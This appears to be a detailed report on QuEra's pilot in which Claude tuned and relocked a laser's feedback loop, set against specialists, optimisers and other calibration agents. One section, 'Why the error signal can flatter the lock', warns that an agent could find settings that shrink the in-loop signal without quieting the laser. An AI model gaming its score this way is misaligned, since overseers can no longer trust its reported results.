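Feedback reduces a frequency error but doesn't remove it, so the frequency of a locked laser still fluctuates. These fluctuations are much slower than the oscillation of the light. "Noise at 220 kilohertz" means that the light's frequency rises and falls slightly 220,000 times a second. A noise spectrum is a graph of how strong the fluctuations are at each rate.

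How much a fluctuation disturbs an atom depends on its rate. A fluctuation that is much slower than Aquila's 0.2-microsecond pulse acts as a constant error Δ during the pulse. If Δ is small, the earlier formula for the probability of a jump puts the chance that the pulse fails at about

(Δ / Ω)²

At Aquila's maximum drive strength, where Ω is 2.5 megahertz, an error of 50 kilohertz makes one pulse in 2,500 fail. A program with 1,000 such pulses would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one failure.

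Fluctuations at a rate close to Ω do more harm than others of the same size, because they stay in sync with the atom's movement between the two states and their effects add up. The effects of much faster fluctuations largely cancel out within the pulse.

University of Colorado Boulder's *Tailoring Record-Breaking Laser Stability for Coordinating Precise Atomic Dances* (2025) calls frequency noise one of the main limitations of lasers in many experiments. It also describes how JILA physicists measured the noise's effect on gates by running strings of gates, each followed by one more gate that should undo the whole string. With a perfect laser, every qubit would return to its starting state, so the physicists used the share that didn't to work out the average error per gate. The results agreed well with their model of the laser's noise, which is good evidence that a quieter laser would improve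 gates further.

### Proportional, integral and derivative feedback

Most servo loops calculate their correction from three terms:

correction = P × error + I × (error added up over time) + D × (rate of change of the error)

P, I and D are adjustable numbers called gains, and engineers call the whole arrangement a PID controller.

The proportional term makes a correction in proportion to the error. By itself it can't fully cancel a steady drift, because it produces a correction only when there is an error. If the drift would move the laser by 10 kilohertz and the proportional gain is 9, the laser settles 1 kilohertz off target, where the 1-kilohertz error produces a 9-kilohertz correction.

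The integral term removes that last kilohertz. It keeps growing as long as any error remains, and it holds its value once the error is zero. But it responds late, so too much of it makes the laser overshoot the target and swing back and forth.

The derivative term damps those swings by reducing the correction when the error is shrinking quickly, before the laser reaches the target. It also reacts strongly to fast detector noise, even though that noise doesn't come from the laser.

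A laser with several actuators has more than three settings because each loop needs its own gains. The lock on QuEra's testbed had twelve, which noze describes as interdependent PID parameters.

### Why feedback makes some noise worse

With a loop gain of G, the loop subtracts G times whatever fluctuation remains. If the fluctuation is n without feedback and y with it, then

y = n − Gy, which gives y = n / (1 + G)

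The correction also arrives slightly late. The delay hardly matters for slow noise, but with fast noise the laser may have swung the other way by the time the correction reaches it. Engineers treat G as a complex number to record both the size and the timing of the correction. The feedback multiplies the noise by 1/|1+G|, so it reduces noise at frequencies where |1+G| is greater than 1 and adds noise where it is less than 1.

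Noise at 220 kilohertz completes a cycle in about 4.5 microseconds. If the correction arrives half a cycle late and is 0.8 times the size of the error, it pushes the laser in the direction it is already moving. G is then −0.8 and |1+G| is 0.2, so the feedback makes this noise five times stronger.

Turning the gain down helps at 220 kilohertz but has a cost elsewhere. The table gives the full calculation for a simple loop with a delay of 1.14 microseconds and a gain that falls in proportion to the noise frequency. (Its numbers are invented.)

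| Noise frequency | Noise multiplied by, at the original gain | Noise multiplied by, at half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kHz | 1/176 | 1/88 |
| 10 kHz | 1/18 | 1/9 |
| 100 kHz | 0.75 | 1.3 |
| 220 kHz | 5 | 1.7 |

Halving the gain cuts the peak at 220 kilohertz to a third of its size, but it doubles the slow noise and makes the loop amplify noise at 100 kilohertz instead of reducing it. Raising the gain above its original value is worse. If G at 220 kilohertz reaches −1, 1 + G is zero and the loop oscillates by itself, like a microphone too close to its loudspeaker, and the lock will probably drop.

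Li, Huie and colleagues (2022) call the resulting peaks "servo bumps" and explain that stabilization loops work by pushing noise to frequencies outside their bandwidth, the range in which they can correct errors. A shorter delay between sensing an error and acting on it widens that range. *A High-Power Clock Laser Spectrally Tailored for High-Fidelity Quantum State Engineering* (2025) identifies this delay as the ultimate limit on bandwidth and reports that the best systems reach a few megahertz.

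Laboratories usually remove servo bumps by sending the light through a high-finesse cavity, which filters out the fast noise but constrains the design of the rest of the system. Li and colleagues instead compare the laser with light that has passed through the reference cavity and use the difference to cancel the bumps. Both methods need extra optics. Improving the PID settings avoids this, but the delay in the feedback loop limits how much it can reduce the bumps.

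### Searching twelve settings

A person can tune three gains by turning one knob at a time and watching the error signal. Tuning twelve is much harder because the best value of one depends on the others. Suppose that raising the proportional gain alone increases the noise from 10 to 12, and raising the derivative gain alone increases it to 11, but raising both reduces it to 6. Someone who tries each change separately will reject both and miss the combination that lowers the noise.

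Claude could not try every combination of settings. Even with only ten values for each setting, there would be a trillion combinations, and testing them at five seconds each would take about 160,000 years. Claude made about 12,500 evaluations, so the result depended almost entirely on the choice of combinations to test.

According to QuEra, the agent changed the settings and then recomputed the full noise spectrum. The spectrum shows changes that a single total can hide. In the table above, halving the gain might reduce the total noise even though it raises the noise at 100 kilohertz. Someone who saw only the total would miss that rise, which might suggest a different setting to adjust next.

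Some of the changes made the lock drop. The agent then went back to the previous settings, so a bad guess did little harm. The recovery controller probably made this trial and error practical, although QuEra doesn't credit it directly. If an expert had been needed to restore the lock each time, the first drop at night would have stopped the search until morning.

QuEra also reports that the search caused no mode hops. That is reassuring, since a badly tuned loop can shake the piezo mirror hard, but weaker evidence of safety than the number of evaluations suggests. The laser hopped on its own 43 times during the whole pilot. If the pilot lasted four weeks, that is about one hop every 16 hours, so there was roughly a one in three chance that no hops would occur during a 17-hour search (12,500 evaluations at five seconds each), even if tuning made no difference. If tuning often provoked hops,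 though, some would have occurred during the search. The PID gains also don't directly move the birefringent filter or the etalon, which is a physical reason to expect tuning to cause few hops.

### Nineteen hours without a drop

The new settings cut the residual noise by a factor of five. To test whether the lock had also become more robust, QuEra left the laser running for about 19 hours, which engineers call a soak test. The lock never dropped during that time, whereas at the old rate of 1.6 drops an hour it would have dropped about 30 times.

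Luck can't explain 19 hours without a drop, because if drops happen independently at an average of 1.6 an hour, the chance of that is less than one in ten trillion. The main alternative explanation is that those hours were unusually calm. Drops caused by people walking past would be rarer at night or at a weekend, so the comparison is fair only if QuEra measured the old rate over similar hours. Even so, the building would have had to be very quiet to prevent all of the roughly 30 expected drops.

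The test provides less evidence about how rare drops have become. Zero drops in 19 hours is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to one every six hours or so, or almost four a day. That would hardly matter on Aquila, because the recovery controller would spend less than a minute a day repairing them. A fault-tolerant machine that runs one program for days needs a much lower rate, because each drop could spoil the program. Showing that drops happen less than once a week would take about three weeks without one.

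### Why the error signal can flatter the lock

Claude judged its settings by the same error signal that the feedback uses to correct the laser. Engineers call this an in-loop measurement. A well-known weakness of such measurements is that the feedback also responds to errors in the signal itself.

Suppose that the laser is exactly on target, but noise in the light detector makes the signal read 5 kilohertz too high. With a gain of 99, the loop moves the laser down by 4.95 kilohertz, and the signal then reads only 0.05. Judging by the signal, the lock is nearly perfect, while the true error is about a hundred times larger, and the feedback caused it. In general, if m is the detector's noise,

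signal = (n + m) / (1 + G)

true error = (n − Gm) / (1 + G)

As the gain rises, the signal approaches zero, and the true error approaches the size of m. Someone who tunes a laser by this signal alone will keep raising the gain after the laser has stopped getting quieter. An agent that tries thousands of settings is especially likely to find ones that shrink the signal without making the laser quieter.

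The in-loop signal also can't show movement of the reference cavity. If the cavity vibrates, the feedback makes the laser follow it, so the difference between them stays small. This is why the JILA laser seemed to run correctly while its vibration protection was off. According to the University of Colorado Boulder, that laser gets its long-term stability from a very cold silicon cavity, which the cooling equipment shakes slightly. A second, simpler cavity at room temperature suppresses the fast noise. Adjusting the gains couldn't have replaced the second cavity, because the gains only determine how well a laser follows its reference.

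Measuring with a separate instrument outside the feedback loop avoids both problems. QuEra made this kind of out-of-loop measurement after the search had finished.

### Claude's settings against a specialist's

According to noze, a specialist retuned the same laser from scratch, using their own method and without seeing Claude's result. QuEra then measured the light under both sets of settings with a phase noise analyser, an instrument that records the noise spectrum independently of the lock. Claude had no access to the analyser during its search, so it couldn't have tuned the settings to suit that instrument.

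The specialist's and Claude's settings performed equally well across most of the spectrum, but Claude's suppressed a narrow resonance peak near 220 kilohertz about a thousandfold compared with the specialist's. A measure of the overall width of the laser's frequency fluctuations, similar to a linewidth, was 58 kilohertz with the specialist's settings and 21 kilohertz with Claude's.

The single peak could account for nearly all of that difference. Independent fluctuations combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If QuEra's width behaves this way, Claude's settings removed √(58² − 21²), or about 54 kilohertz, of noise, and the remaining noise was 21 kilohertz in both cases.

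A peak like this can come from a mechanical part that rings at 220 kilohertz or from the loop itself, as in the worked example. If it came from the loop, the specialist's settings were close to instability. Noise analysers usually plot power, and a thousandfold drop in power is about a 32-fold drop in the size of the fluctuation. For feedback to amplify noise 32 times, G has to be about −0.97, and at −1 the loop oscillates. An expert watching the total error could miss a narrow peak, because it may add little to an already noisy in-loop signal. Sergio Cantu of QuEra described the system as "catching noise that's easy to miss by hand".

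In the subheading of its press release, QuEra says that Claude held the laser "steadier than a specialist's manual tune". In the body, it says more cautiously that Claude's settings matched the specialist's and corrected a flaw that the manual tune had left behind. Both statements fit the data, but the second describes what happened better. Claude avoided one large mistake that accounted for most of the total noise, but it wasn't better at tuning in general.

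Claude also had more time than the specialist. By QuEra's account, a manual tuning session takes up to half an hour, whereas Claude could keep searching all night. A specialist who had seen the analyser's plot might have removed the peak in another half hour. The result still has most of its practical value, because a laboratory wants a quiet laser and Claude's hours cost less than a specialist's. But QuEra has reported only one comparison, with one specialist and one laser. A different expert might have avoided the peak, or Claude might have left one on another run.

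Claude's improvement over the specialist was also smaller than the headline factor of five. Its settings reduced the width by a factor of 2.8 compared with a fresh expert tune. The factor of five is relative to the laser's previous settings, and was measured on the signal that Claude was trying to reduce. A fresh manual tune was as good as Claude's over most of the spectrum, so part of the fivefold gain presumably came just from retuning the laser.

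### What 21 kilohertz means for the atoms

QuEra's illustrative requirement for the lasers that drive logical qubits is that the light's frequency stay within ±1 kilohertz of its target. The 21-kilohertz width is a different measure that adds up fluctuations at many rates, including fast ones that quickly reverse, so the two figures cannot be compared directly.

The difference shows up in the phase of a qubit, the clock hand described earlier. A constant error of 1 kilohertz turns the hand by only 1.4 degrees in 4 microseconds, but the error grows to a full turn after a thousandth of a second. If the laser's frequency is instead exactly right on average but swings by 21 kilohertz in each direction, 300,000 times a second, the hand moves back and forth by about 4 degrees (21/300 of a radian). This movement doesn't grow with time, so the constant 1 kilohertz error does more damage over a long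 calculation.

If most of the 21 kilohertz were slow noise, however, the laser would miss the target badly. The single figure doesn't show how much of the noise is slow, so it doesn't show whether the tuned laser is good enough for logical qubits. The full spectrum would show that breakdown, and a separate record of the average frequency over hours would show how far the laser drifts.

For a single pulse, the improvement is easier to estimate. If the fluctuations are slow compared with a 0.2-microsecond pulse, as those at 220 kilohertz are, the formula from the start of this section gives these failure rates at Aquila's maximum drive strength:

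| Settings | Width | Pulses that fail because of laser noise |
|---|---|---|
| The specialist's | 58 kHz | About 1 in 1,900 |
| Claude's | 21 kHz | About 1 in 14,000 |

These rates are only estimates, because QuEra hasn't published a gate measurement made with the tuned laser. They would be four times higher if a second stage doubled the light's frequency, as in the Harvard experiments, because that would also double the frequency fluctuations. The laser is also only one source of error. The 29-kilohertz variation in Aquila's detuning would by itself make about one pulse in 7,400 fail. Reducing the laser's noise from 58 to 21 kilohertz is a substantial improvement, but reducing it much further would help less because the other errors would remain.

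### A second wavelength in one night

QuEra then had the agent tune the lock at a second wavelength of the laser. Gains that work at one wavelength often don't work at another, because the loop can behave differently. The laser crystal amplifies the light by a different amount, the cavity mirrors may reflect more or less of it, and the same piezo movement produces a different frequency shift.

According to QuEra, preparing a laser for a new wavelength normally takes weeks of hands-on work. Claude found the settings in one unattended overnight run and reduced the laser's noise by a factor of about ten.

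Comparing one night with several weeks may overstate how much time Claude saved. The press release says that the first tuning campaign also took weeks, and that the safety practices and measurements from it made the one-night run possible. A specialist with the same tools might also have finished sooner. Setting up a new wavelength by hand presumably also includes aligning mirrors and other optics, which a software agent can't do.

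The tenfold figure also depends on how badly the laser was performing at the start. The baseline was the state the agent found it in, and a laser that nobody has tuned carefully at that wavelength has plenty of room for improvement. A better baseline would be a fresh tune by a specialist, measured with the analyser, as in the comparison above. The second run does show that the method wasn't specific to one set of conditions and that it could work overnight without anyone correcting it.

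### Which run do the millivolt figures describe?

noze's summary of the longer case study gives another set of numbers. Over 363 experiments and 16 unattended hours, Claude reduced the residual error from 15.7 to 1.55 millivolts. noze doesn't say which wavelength this was, and QuEra's figures point in both directions.

The tenfold reduction and the 16-hour duration both fit the second wavelength. QuEra reports the same reduction for that run, and 16 hours is about one unattended night, whereas the first campaign took weeks. The 363 experiments also don't match the 12,500 evaluations, unless each experiment included about 34 evaluations.

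But noze says that the 15.7 millivolts came from a specialist's tuning, and that the specialist then retuned the same laser for the blind comparison. QuEra's press release connects that comparison with the fivefold improvement and describes the second wavelength separately. If noze has the order of events right, the millivolt figures belong to the first campaign, and the fivefold and tenfold reductions must describe different quantities. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* raises this possibility. The reductions could, for example, cover different parts of the spectrum.

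The second wavelength seems somewhat more likely, because a short summary could easily have merged two runs, while a match in both the ratio and the duration is unlikely to be a coincidence. That isn't enough to establish it, and the millivolt figures shouldn't count as a third success. They are also in-loop readings, and they can't be converted to kilohertz because noze doesn't give the change in the error signal, in millivolts, for each kilohertz of error.

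### Tuning still needs the AI

When QuEra announced the pilot in August 2026, an agent still had to carry out the tuning. As of early December, QuEra had reported no change.

Once Claude has found twelve good settings, the servo loop can keep the laser's noise low with Claude disconnected. Claude is needed again when those settings no longer work well, for instance after the laser has aged, someone has realigned it or the laboratory has moved to a new wavelength.

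The recovery experiments led to a program that contains what Claude learned, but the tuning experiments produced only a set of values for one laser at one wavelength. No program contains the method Claude used to find those values. A fixed program would need either explicit rules for choosing the next change from a noise spectrum or a numerical optimiser to make those choices instead of Claude.

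## Choosing between a fixed script, a numerical optimiser and an AI agent

Laboratories relocked and tuned lasers automatically long before language models could operate equipment. QuEra compared Claude's work with a human expert's and with the company's earlier script, but not with the other methods engineers use for these jobs. Comparing Claude with those methods gives some idea of which parts of the pilot needed a language model.

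### Scanning for the resonance

Most automatic relocking works in three stages. A program moves one control back and forth until a signal appears, checks that it is the right signal, and switches the feedback on. The trapped-ion group at ETH Zurich built this into the electronics that run its servo loop. Red Pitaya's *Autonomous Sub-100ms Laser Relocking in Trapped-Ion Quantum Experiments*, published by the company that makes the circuit board, describes the steps:

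1. When the light coming through the cavity falls below a threshold, the program freezes the feedback. The error voltage is zero far from a resonance as well as exactly on it, so the feedback can't detect the loss by itself.
2. The program sweeps the piezo over a narrow range.
3. It doubles the width of the sweep after each pass until light comes through again. Four doublings make the sweep 16 times wider, so even a distant resonance takes only a few passes to find.
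4. It moves the piezo smoothly to the resonance and switches the feedback back on.

The first version recovered in under 100 milliseconds after knocks to the table and blocked beams, about nine times faster than the quickest recovery in QuEra's trials. Red Pitaya doesn't give the number of attempts. *A Field-Deployable 2U Ultra-Stable Laser with Sub-Hertz Linewidth* (2026) reports about 100 relocks by a similar program on another laser, with a median time of 1.14 seconds and 98% taking no more than 1.5 seconds. That test measured the procedure's repeatability, not its ability to recover from different faults.

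The second stage is harder when several signals look alike. *Linien*, a free program described by Wiegand, Leykauf and colleagues (2022), locks lasers to the frequencies that atoms absorb. The user marks the wanted line in a recorded spectrum. Linien then records several more spectra, keeps the peaks that appear in all of them, and turns these into an instruction such as "after a peak of this height and another of that height, wait this long and switch on the feedback". The electronics follow the instruction during the sweep itself, so a jittery laser has little time to move away. Linien found the right line in all 100 simulated runs. Its developers intended this feature for choosing the first lock point, not for relocking, but both tasks involve recognising the right signal.

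A reference cavity's resonances have no such pattern, so the program needs a wavemeter to tell them apart. *Tutorial on laser locking techniques and the manufacturing of vapor cells* (2024) describes this as a routine use of a wavemeter. The double check in Claude's controller was therefore standard practice.

QuEra hasn't explained how its earlier automatic relocking worked, but a simple scan would be enough for many common disturbances.

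### Where a scan fails

After a mode hop, scanning the piezo alone can't reach the target. Scanning every control would take far longer, because the numbers of positions multiply. With 20 positions for the birefringent filter, 50 for the etalon and 200 for the piezo, there are 200,000 combinations. At a hundredth of a second each, that is 33 minutes, and a motor-driven filter would be much slower. (These numbers are invented.)

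Even a complete scan might fail, because the laser can stay in the wrong mode when the settings are exactly right. A recovery program therefore has to reach those settings through the right sequence of moves.

Physicists had automated recovery from mode hops in simpler lasers at least ten years before QuEra's pilot. *A low maintenance Sr optical lattice clock* (2016) describes a program that does this for diode lasers. It ramps the piezo while reading a wavemeter, then steps the laser's current to move the hop-free range towards the wanted wavelength. Those lasers needed two controls, while QuEra's has three, two of which have their own sets of preferred modes. Claude worked out reliable moves for this more complicated case.

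### Letting an optimiser choose the next trial

A numerical optimiser is an algorithm that proposes settings, receives a score for them and uses the scores so far to choose what to try next. Bayesian optimisation is a common type for experiments in which each trial is slow. It keeps a statistical model that gives a predicted score, and an uncertainty, for every setting it hasn't tried. A usual rule is to try the setting with the highest expected improvement:

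expected improvement = average of max(score − best so far, 0)

Suppose the best score so far is 10. Setting A will almost certainly score 10.5, so its expected improvement is 0.5. Setting B is equally likely to score 6 or 12. Its average is only 9, but its expected improvement is 1, because it has a half chance of improving the score by 2. The optimiser tries B first because B's possible gain is larger and a low score uses up only one trial.

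In *Rapid and robust laser-frequency auto-locking*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this method to find a rubidium line with a diode laser and compared it with a scan that started at one end of the range. On the fine grid, each method found the line in all 100 of its searches.

| Grid | Average steps, scan | Average steps, Bayesian | Average time, scan | Average time, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
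| 65 positions | 44.76 | 5.52 | 36.15 s | 7.08 s |
| 11 positions | 9.12 | 5.02 | 8.7 s | 3.8 s |

The comparison overstates the optimiser's advantage, because the line was usually nearer the far end of the range. Trying the positions in random order would take an average of 33 steps on the fine grid and 6 on the coarse one. Bayesian optimisation is still far better than random order on the fine grid, but only slightly better on the coarse one. In six of its 100 fine-grid searches, it took much longer than usual because a large jump in voltage made the piezo ring and distorted the signal.

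Jiang and colleagues tested only a range without mode hops and left diagnosing hops to future work. Hops cause problems for this kind of optimiser because it relies on the same setting giving roughly the same result each time. With the control set to 50, as in the earlier example, the laser might be in either of two modes.

One way round this is to optimise the moves instead of the final positions. Each trial would start in the same wrong mode, and the optimiser would adjust how far to sweep a control, how quickly to ease it back and where to stop. The score would be how far the laser ended up from the target wavelength. This could work well, but the optimiser would only improve the numbers in a recovery procedure. Claude also wrote the procedure, whereas someone using an optimiser would first have to work one out for this mode and then for the other states the laser can fall into.

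Lock tuning suits a numerical optimiser much better, because the list of settings is fixed and the noise serves as a score. Linien already includes an optimiser for a related job, choosing the frequency and strength of the laser's modulation. Its algorithm, CMA-ES, tries a batch of settings and generates the next batch around the most successful ones. It finds good values for the two settings in about 100 trials, which take about a minute.

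*LLM-based Multi-Agent Copilot for Quantum Sensor* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used Bayesian optimisation to trap and cool rubidium atoms. The optimiser found the best values of five trap settings in about 100 trials. It ran 500 trials for the next cooling stage, which had six settings and had to balance a low temperature against a large number of atoms. At QuEra, Claude made about 12,500 evaluations of twelve settings. The problems are too different for a direct comparison, but 12,500 trials would have been a generous number for an optimiser.

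### Learning a sequence of moves

In reinforcement learning, a program makes many attempts at a task, receives rewards for good results and learns what to do in each situation. It can learn a sequence of moves, so the method in principle suits a laser whose mode depends on its history.

The many attempts usually take place in a simulator. In *Applying reinforcement learning to optical cavity locking tasks*, Bawaj and Svizzeretto (2025) trained programs to lock simulated cavities, including one similar to those in the Virgo gravitational-wave detector. The programs locked them reliably but have not yet been used on real optics, where the electronics will have to run them with very little delay.

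A simulator of QuEra's laser would have to reproduce mode hops accurately. Training on the real testbed might be practical, since 10,000 attempts at 10 seconds each would take about 28 hours. But the result would normally be a neural network, whose rules an engineer can't read line by line, so QuEra would lose one of the main advantages of its present controller.

### Agents that calibrate quantum hardware

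Other groups have used language models to run calibration, mostly for superconducting qubits. Each of these qubits has its own frequency and needs its own control pulses, so large processors take a lot of work to set up. *Agents for self-driving laboratories applied to quantum computing* (2024) describes agents that calibrated and operated a 16-qubit processor. The agents also entangled three of its qubits when asked in ordinary language.

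Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Calibration*, went much further, using an AI agent to calibrate a 112-qubit processor. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but ran it on a Qwen language model they had trained for calibration. Experts first guided the agent on a single-qubit device, then helped it with unfamiliar errors on a 16-qubit one. The system stored what it learned as "skills", decision trees that specify what to measure, when to accept a result and when to go back a step.

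The agent calibrated 108 of the 112 qubits in 4.7 hours. Xu and colleagues estimate that an expert would need 18 to 24 hours. In a timed comparison on 16 of the qubits, an expert took 3.8 hours and the agent took 0.6, and their results agreed for 14 qubits. Someone had to reconnect cables during the agent's run.

The expert's work was more thorough than the agent's in ways that speed and the number of calibrated qubits don't show. It gave usable energy-lifetime measurements for all 112 qubits, and the median time for which a qubit kept its phase was 14.4 microseconds, compared with 7.9 for the agent. The expert had tuned each qubit to the point where magnetic noise affects it least, while the agent only got close.

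The skills look similar to the decision tree in Claude's controller, but a language model still has to follow them. When Xu and colleagues gave their models a new skill for a different chip, the best model followed it in all six sessions. Two smaller models failed, and one of them repeated the procedure from its training. A laboratory that keeps an agent in control therefore has to test it again whenever the model changes.

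The experiment closest to QuEra's machines involved optical tweezers. In *Large Language Model Steering of Acousto-Optic Tweezer Arrays*, Sheng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) wanted to make 100 traps equally bright by adjusting 20 radio signals, one for each row and column. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recommended a strategy, conventional software did the calculations, and a physicist approved every change.

At first, the software corrected the rows and columns separately. The unevenness, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, fell from 20.30% to about 3% in 16 rounds, then stalled near 2%. GPT-5.5 then recommended measuring how each of the 20 signals affected each of the 100 traps, because the remaining errors no longer followed rows and columns. With a model based on these measurements, the unevenness reached 1.57% in round 27 and was about 1.7% after round 30.

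An ordinary optimiser would not have suggested that change of approach. However, Sheng and colleagues don't claim to have beaten an expert-designed controller or to have saved measurements. The count of 30 rounds also excludes the extra measurements for the new model. They cite earlier work on another array of 100 beams, in which a random search combined with ordinary feedback reached a 2% error in about four minutes.

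Agents don't always change their approach when they should. QLab reports that the Duke trapped-ion agent extended the time a qubit kept its phase from about 180 microseconds to 1.5 milliseconds, but only after an operator redirected it.

Agents may also help to find faults in equipment, which Claude couldn't do in QuEra's pilot. Sha and colleagues built a system of several agents that ran the optimiser for their atom-cooling experiment. They then deliberately introduced faults, and the system ran 50 trials with varied settings to see which settings no longer affected the number of atoms. When the researchers held the brightness of the cooling light constant, the correlation between the brightness setting and the number of atoms fell about a hundredfold, which identified the faulty setting. A fault in the magnetic field weakened the correlations for two settings, so the test only narrowed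 the fault to those two. The same test on a laser could show that a control had stopped working, but not whether the cause was a loose cable or a broken motor.

### The approaches side by side

| | Script written by people | Numerical optimiser | Agent that stays in control | Script written by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people must specify | Each kind of fault and its remedy | Settings, limits and a score | Goal, tools and limits | Goal, tools, limits and a test of success |
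| Trials on the hardware | As many as the engineers have time for | About 100 to 500 for five or six settings | 30 rounds plus extra measurements for the tweezers, about 12,500 for QuEra's tuning | Hundreds of overnight passes at QuEra |
| Unforeseen faults | Usually fails | Keeps adjusting the same settings | May find a new approach or persist with a bad one | Usually fails once the agent has gone |
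| Inspection | Engineers can read every rule | Engineers can read the algorithm and its trials | Engineers can read the log, but can't predict the next decision | Engineers can read every rule |
| Running cost | Very low | Laser time for each new search | Laser time and model use | Very low after development |

The approach in the last column suits recovery especially well. Because the same faults recur, the search can be run once and the resulting program reused with little computation.

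The choice is less clear for tuning, partly because an agent can use an optimiser as a tool, as Sha and colleagues' system did. QuEra says that Claude mapped which of the twelve settings mattered and then searched among them. It doesn't say whether Claude chose each of the 12,500 combinations itself or wrote a search program to do so. If Claude wrote a program, a numerical optimiser may have done most of the searching, with Claude setting it up and interpreting the results.

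### The missing comparison

QuEra compared Claude only with the specialist. It has published no test of Claude against a numerical optimiser with the same twelve settings and number of trials.

*Large Language Models for Human-Machine Collaborative Particle Accelerator Tuning through Natural Language* (Kaiser, Eichler and Lauscher, 2024) reports such a test on a simulated accelerator in which five magnets steer and focus an electron beam. The researchers gave each method 50 trials to bring the beam to a target position and size, and repeated the task nine times with each method.

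| Method | Average reduction in the beam's error |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 99% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 93% |
| Extremum seeking, a simpler optimiser | 71% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, the best of 14 language models | 50% |

These scores are weak evidence of what Claude can do in 2026, because GPT-4 Turbo was a much weaker model and had to reply with the next five numbers without writing or running any code. It did best when the prompt presented the task as a pure mathematics problem and didn't mention an accelerator. The test's design is still a good one for QuEra to copy.

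QuEra could compare Claude with Bayesian optimisation, CMA-ES and a random search on the laser, giving all four the same starting settings and limits. With 500 five-second trials, each run would take 42 minutes plus Claude's thinking time, and ten runs of each method would take about 28 hours of laser time. QuEra should mix up the order of the runs, since the laser changes as the laboratory warms and cools. A phase noise analyser would measure the laser's noise at the final settings, and none of the methods would have access to its readings.

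The result could depend on the score the optimisers use. If it measured only the total noise in the error signal, they might leave a narrow peak like the one the specialist missed near 220 kilohertz, whereas Claude had the whole spectrum. A second round could use a score that also penalises the tallest peak. If the optimisers then did as well as Claude, its advantage in the first round would have come from seeing the spectrum, and engineers could write an ordinary program that uses the spectrum too.

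That would be useful to know, because QuEra plans to turn the tuning procedure into a standalone tool. If a numerical optimiser matched Claude, the tool wouldn't need a language model. If Claude reached the same noise level in far fewer trials, keeping it available for new wavelengths would make more sense. If even the random search did well, good settings must be common and the problem easier than it looked.

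The test should also count the hours people spend preparing each method. Kaiser and colleagues point out that the best optimisers need an expert to adapt them to every new task, which has slowed their adoption at accelerators. Claude might need more trials than an optimiser and still save staff time if it can connect the instruments, choose a score and write the search program itself.

### A laser that needs less control

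Better hardware could remove some of these problems. In October 2026, Photonics Online's *A Laser That Stays Locked Without Active Control* described a chip-based laser from EPFL, a Swiss technical university. Some of its light enters a tiny resonator on the chip and returns to the laser, pulling the laser's frequency towards the resonator's. This existing technique, called self-injection locking, normally works only at particular currents and when the returning light travels a precise distance, so most such lasers need electronics to keep them in the right state.

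The EPFL team designed the chip so that the stable states overlap, which lets the laser pass from one to the next without losing its lock as the current changes. The team varied the current from 154 to 300 milliamps, and at every value they measured, the frequency noise was more than 5,000 times lower than without the resonator. They could also tune the laser over more than 1.5 gigahertz without a mode hop. That is about the spacing between resonances in the Harvard cavity, so a laser with this range could always reach one of them.

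The laser's intrinsic linewidth was below 10 hertz, but that figure covers only fast random noise. The chip's resonator can still drift, so a laser for Rydberg excitation would also need a stable reference, a check of its absolute wavelength and enough power at the right wavelength. Photonics Online describes the chip laser as a laboratory device that needs more engineering and packaging before anyone can use it elsewhere. For machines that already contain titanium-sapphire lasers, recovery software is the more practical choice.

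## From one laser to computers at customer sites

QuEra's commercial argument for the pilot is about staffing. In its August press release, QuEra says that quantum computers are becoming products that customers run themselves, further from the engineers who know the machines best, and that each generation has more lasers than the last. If every laser needs an expert from time to time, the number of experts limits how many computers QuEra can support.

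QuEra already has machines far from Boston. Its Gemini computer is at the same site as the ABCI-Q supercomputer in Japan, and in March 2026 QuEra was looking for a laser engineer to support its newest hardware at Harwell in England.

### Libra and the machines after it

In June, QuEra (2026) set a target of more than 256 logical qubits for Libra, which is due on Amazon Braket in 2028. Libra's planned logical error rate is one in a million. If that rate applies to each operation, a program with a million operations would have one uncorrected error on average.

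QuEra's *Introducing PPVM* says Libra will use more than 10,000 atoms, or about 40 per logical qubit. A successor capable of about a billion operations is due in 2028 or 2029. Mitchell (2026), in *Quantum Computing Startup QuEra Says It Will Leapfrog Everyone*, reports that QuEra also promises thousands of error-corrected qubits by 2029.

Customers will reach Libra through the cloud, so they won't need their own laser experts. Reducing the need for these experts matters more when the machine is on a customer's premises. QuEra plans to work with Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) to connect such machines to supercomputers. In June 2026, HPE named QuEra as one of eight companies helping it build test systems that combine quantum computers with supercomputers. QuEra says the pilot means a supercomputing centre would need very little of a laser specialist's time, rather than a specialist on site.

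QuEra doesn't say how many lasers its machines have, but more atoms need more light. Aquila has about 600 traps for 256 atoms. At the same ratio, 10,000 atoms would need more than 23,000 traps, and about 40 times as much trapping light if each trap were equally bright. The number of delicate frequency locks may grow more slowly, because trapping light tolerates larger frequency errors than the Rydberg drive and one locked laser can feed several amplifiers.

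### How much expert time the lasers take

QuEra estimates that an expert spends 5 to 10 minutes on each lost lock, 15 to 30 minutes on each tuning session and several weeks on each new wavelength. It doesn't say how often each job comes up, so any yearly total needs assumptions. The table assumes a machine with ten lasers, each of which an expert relocks and tunes once a month. It uses the midpoints of QuEra's ranges and allows three 40-hour weeks for one new wavelength.

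| Job | Times a year | Expert hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Relocking | 120 | 15 |
| Tuning | 120 | 45 |
| Setting up a new wavelength | 1 | 120 |
| Total | | 180 |

On these assumptions, a machine takes up about a tenth of one specialist's working year. The share may be lower at a customer's site, because all rubidium atoms need the same wavelengths and a customer would rarely have to set up a new wavelength. QuEra mostly does that job when it designs or builds a machine, so it would get most of the benefit from doing it overnight.

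The total also depends heavily on how often the lasers fail. The testbed laser hopped 43 times on its own during the pilot. If the pilot lasted four weeks, ten such lasers would together hop about 15 times a day, and relocking them would take an expert almost two hours a day. The machine would be down about 8% of the time even if the expert were always beside it. Aquila's uptime is above 99%, so its lasers must need an expert far less often.

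The stronger part of QuEra's argument is that faults can happen at any hour. In the table, relocking takes only 15 hours a year, but a fault occurs every three days on average, and keeping an expert on site around the clock would take at least five people on 40-hour weeks. The controller removes most of this need. If it failed as often as in the timed trials, an expert would be needed about once a year on this machine, or about 40 times a year if the lasers hopped as often as the one on the testbed.

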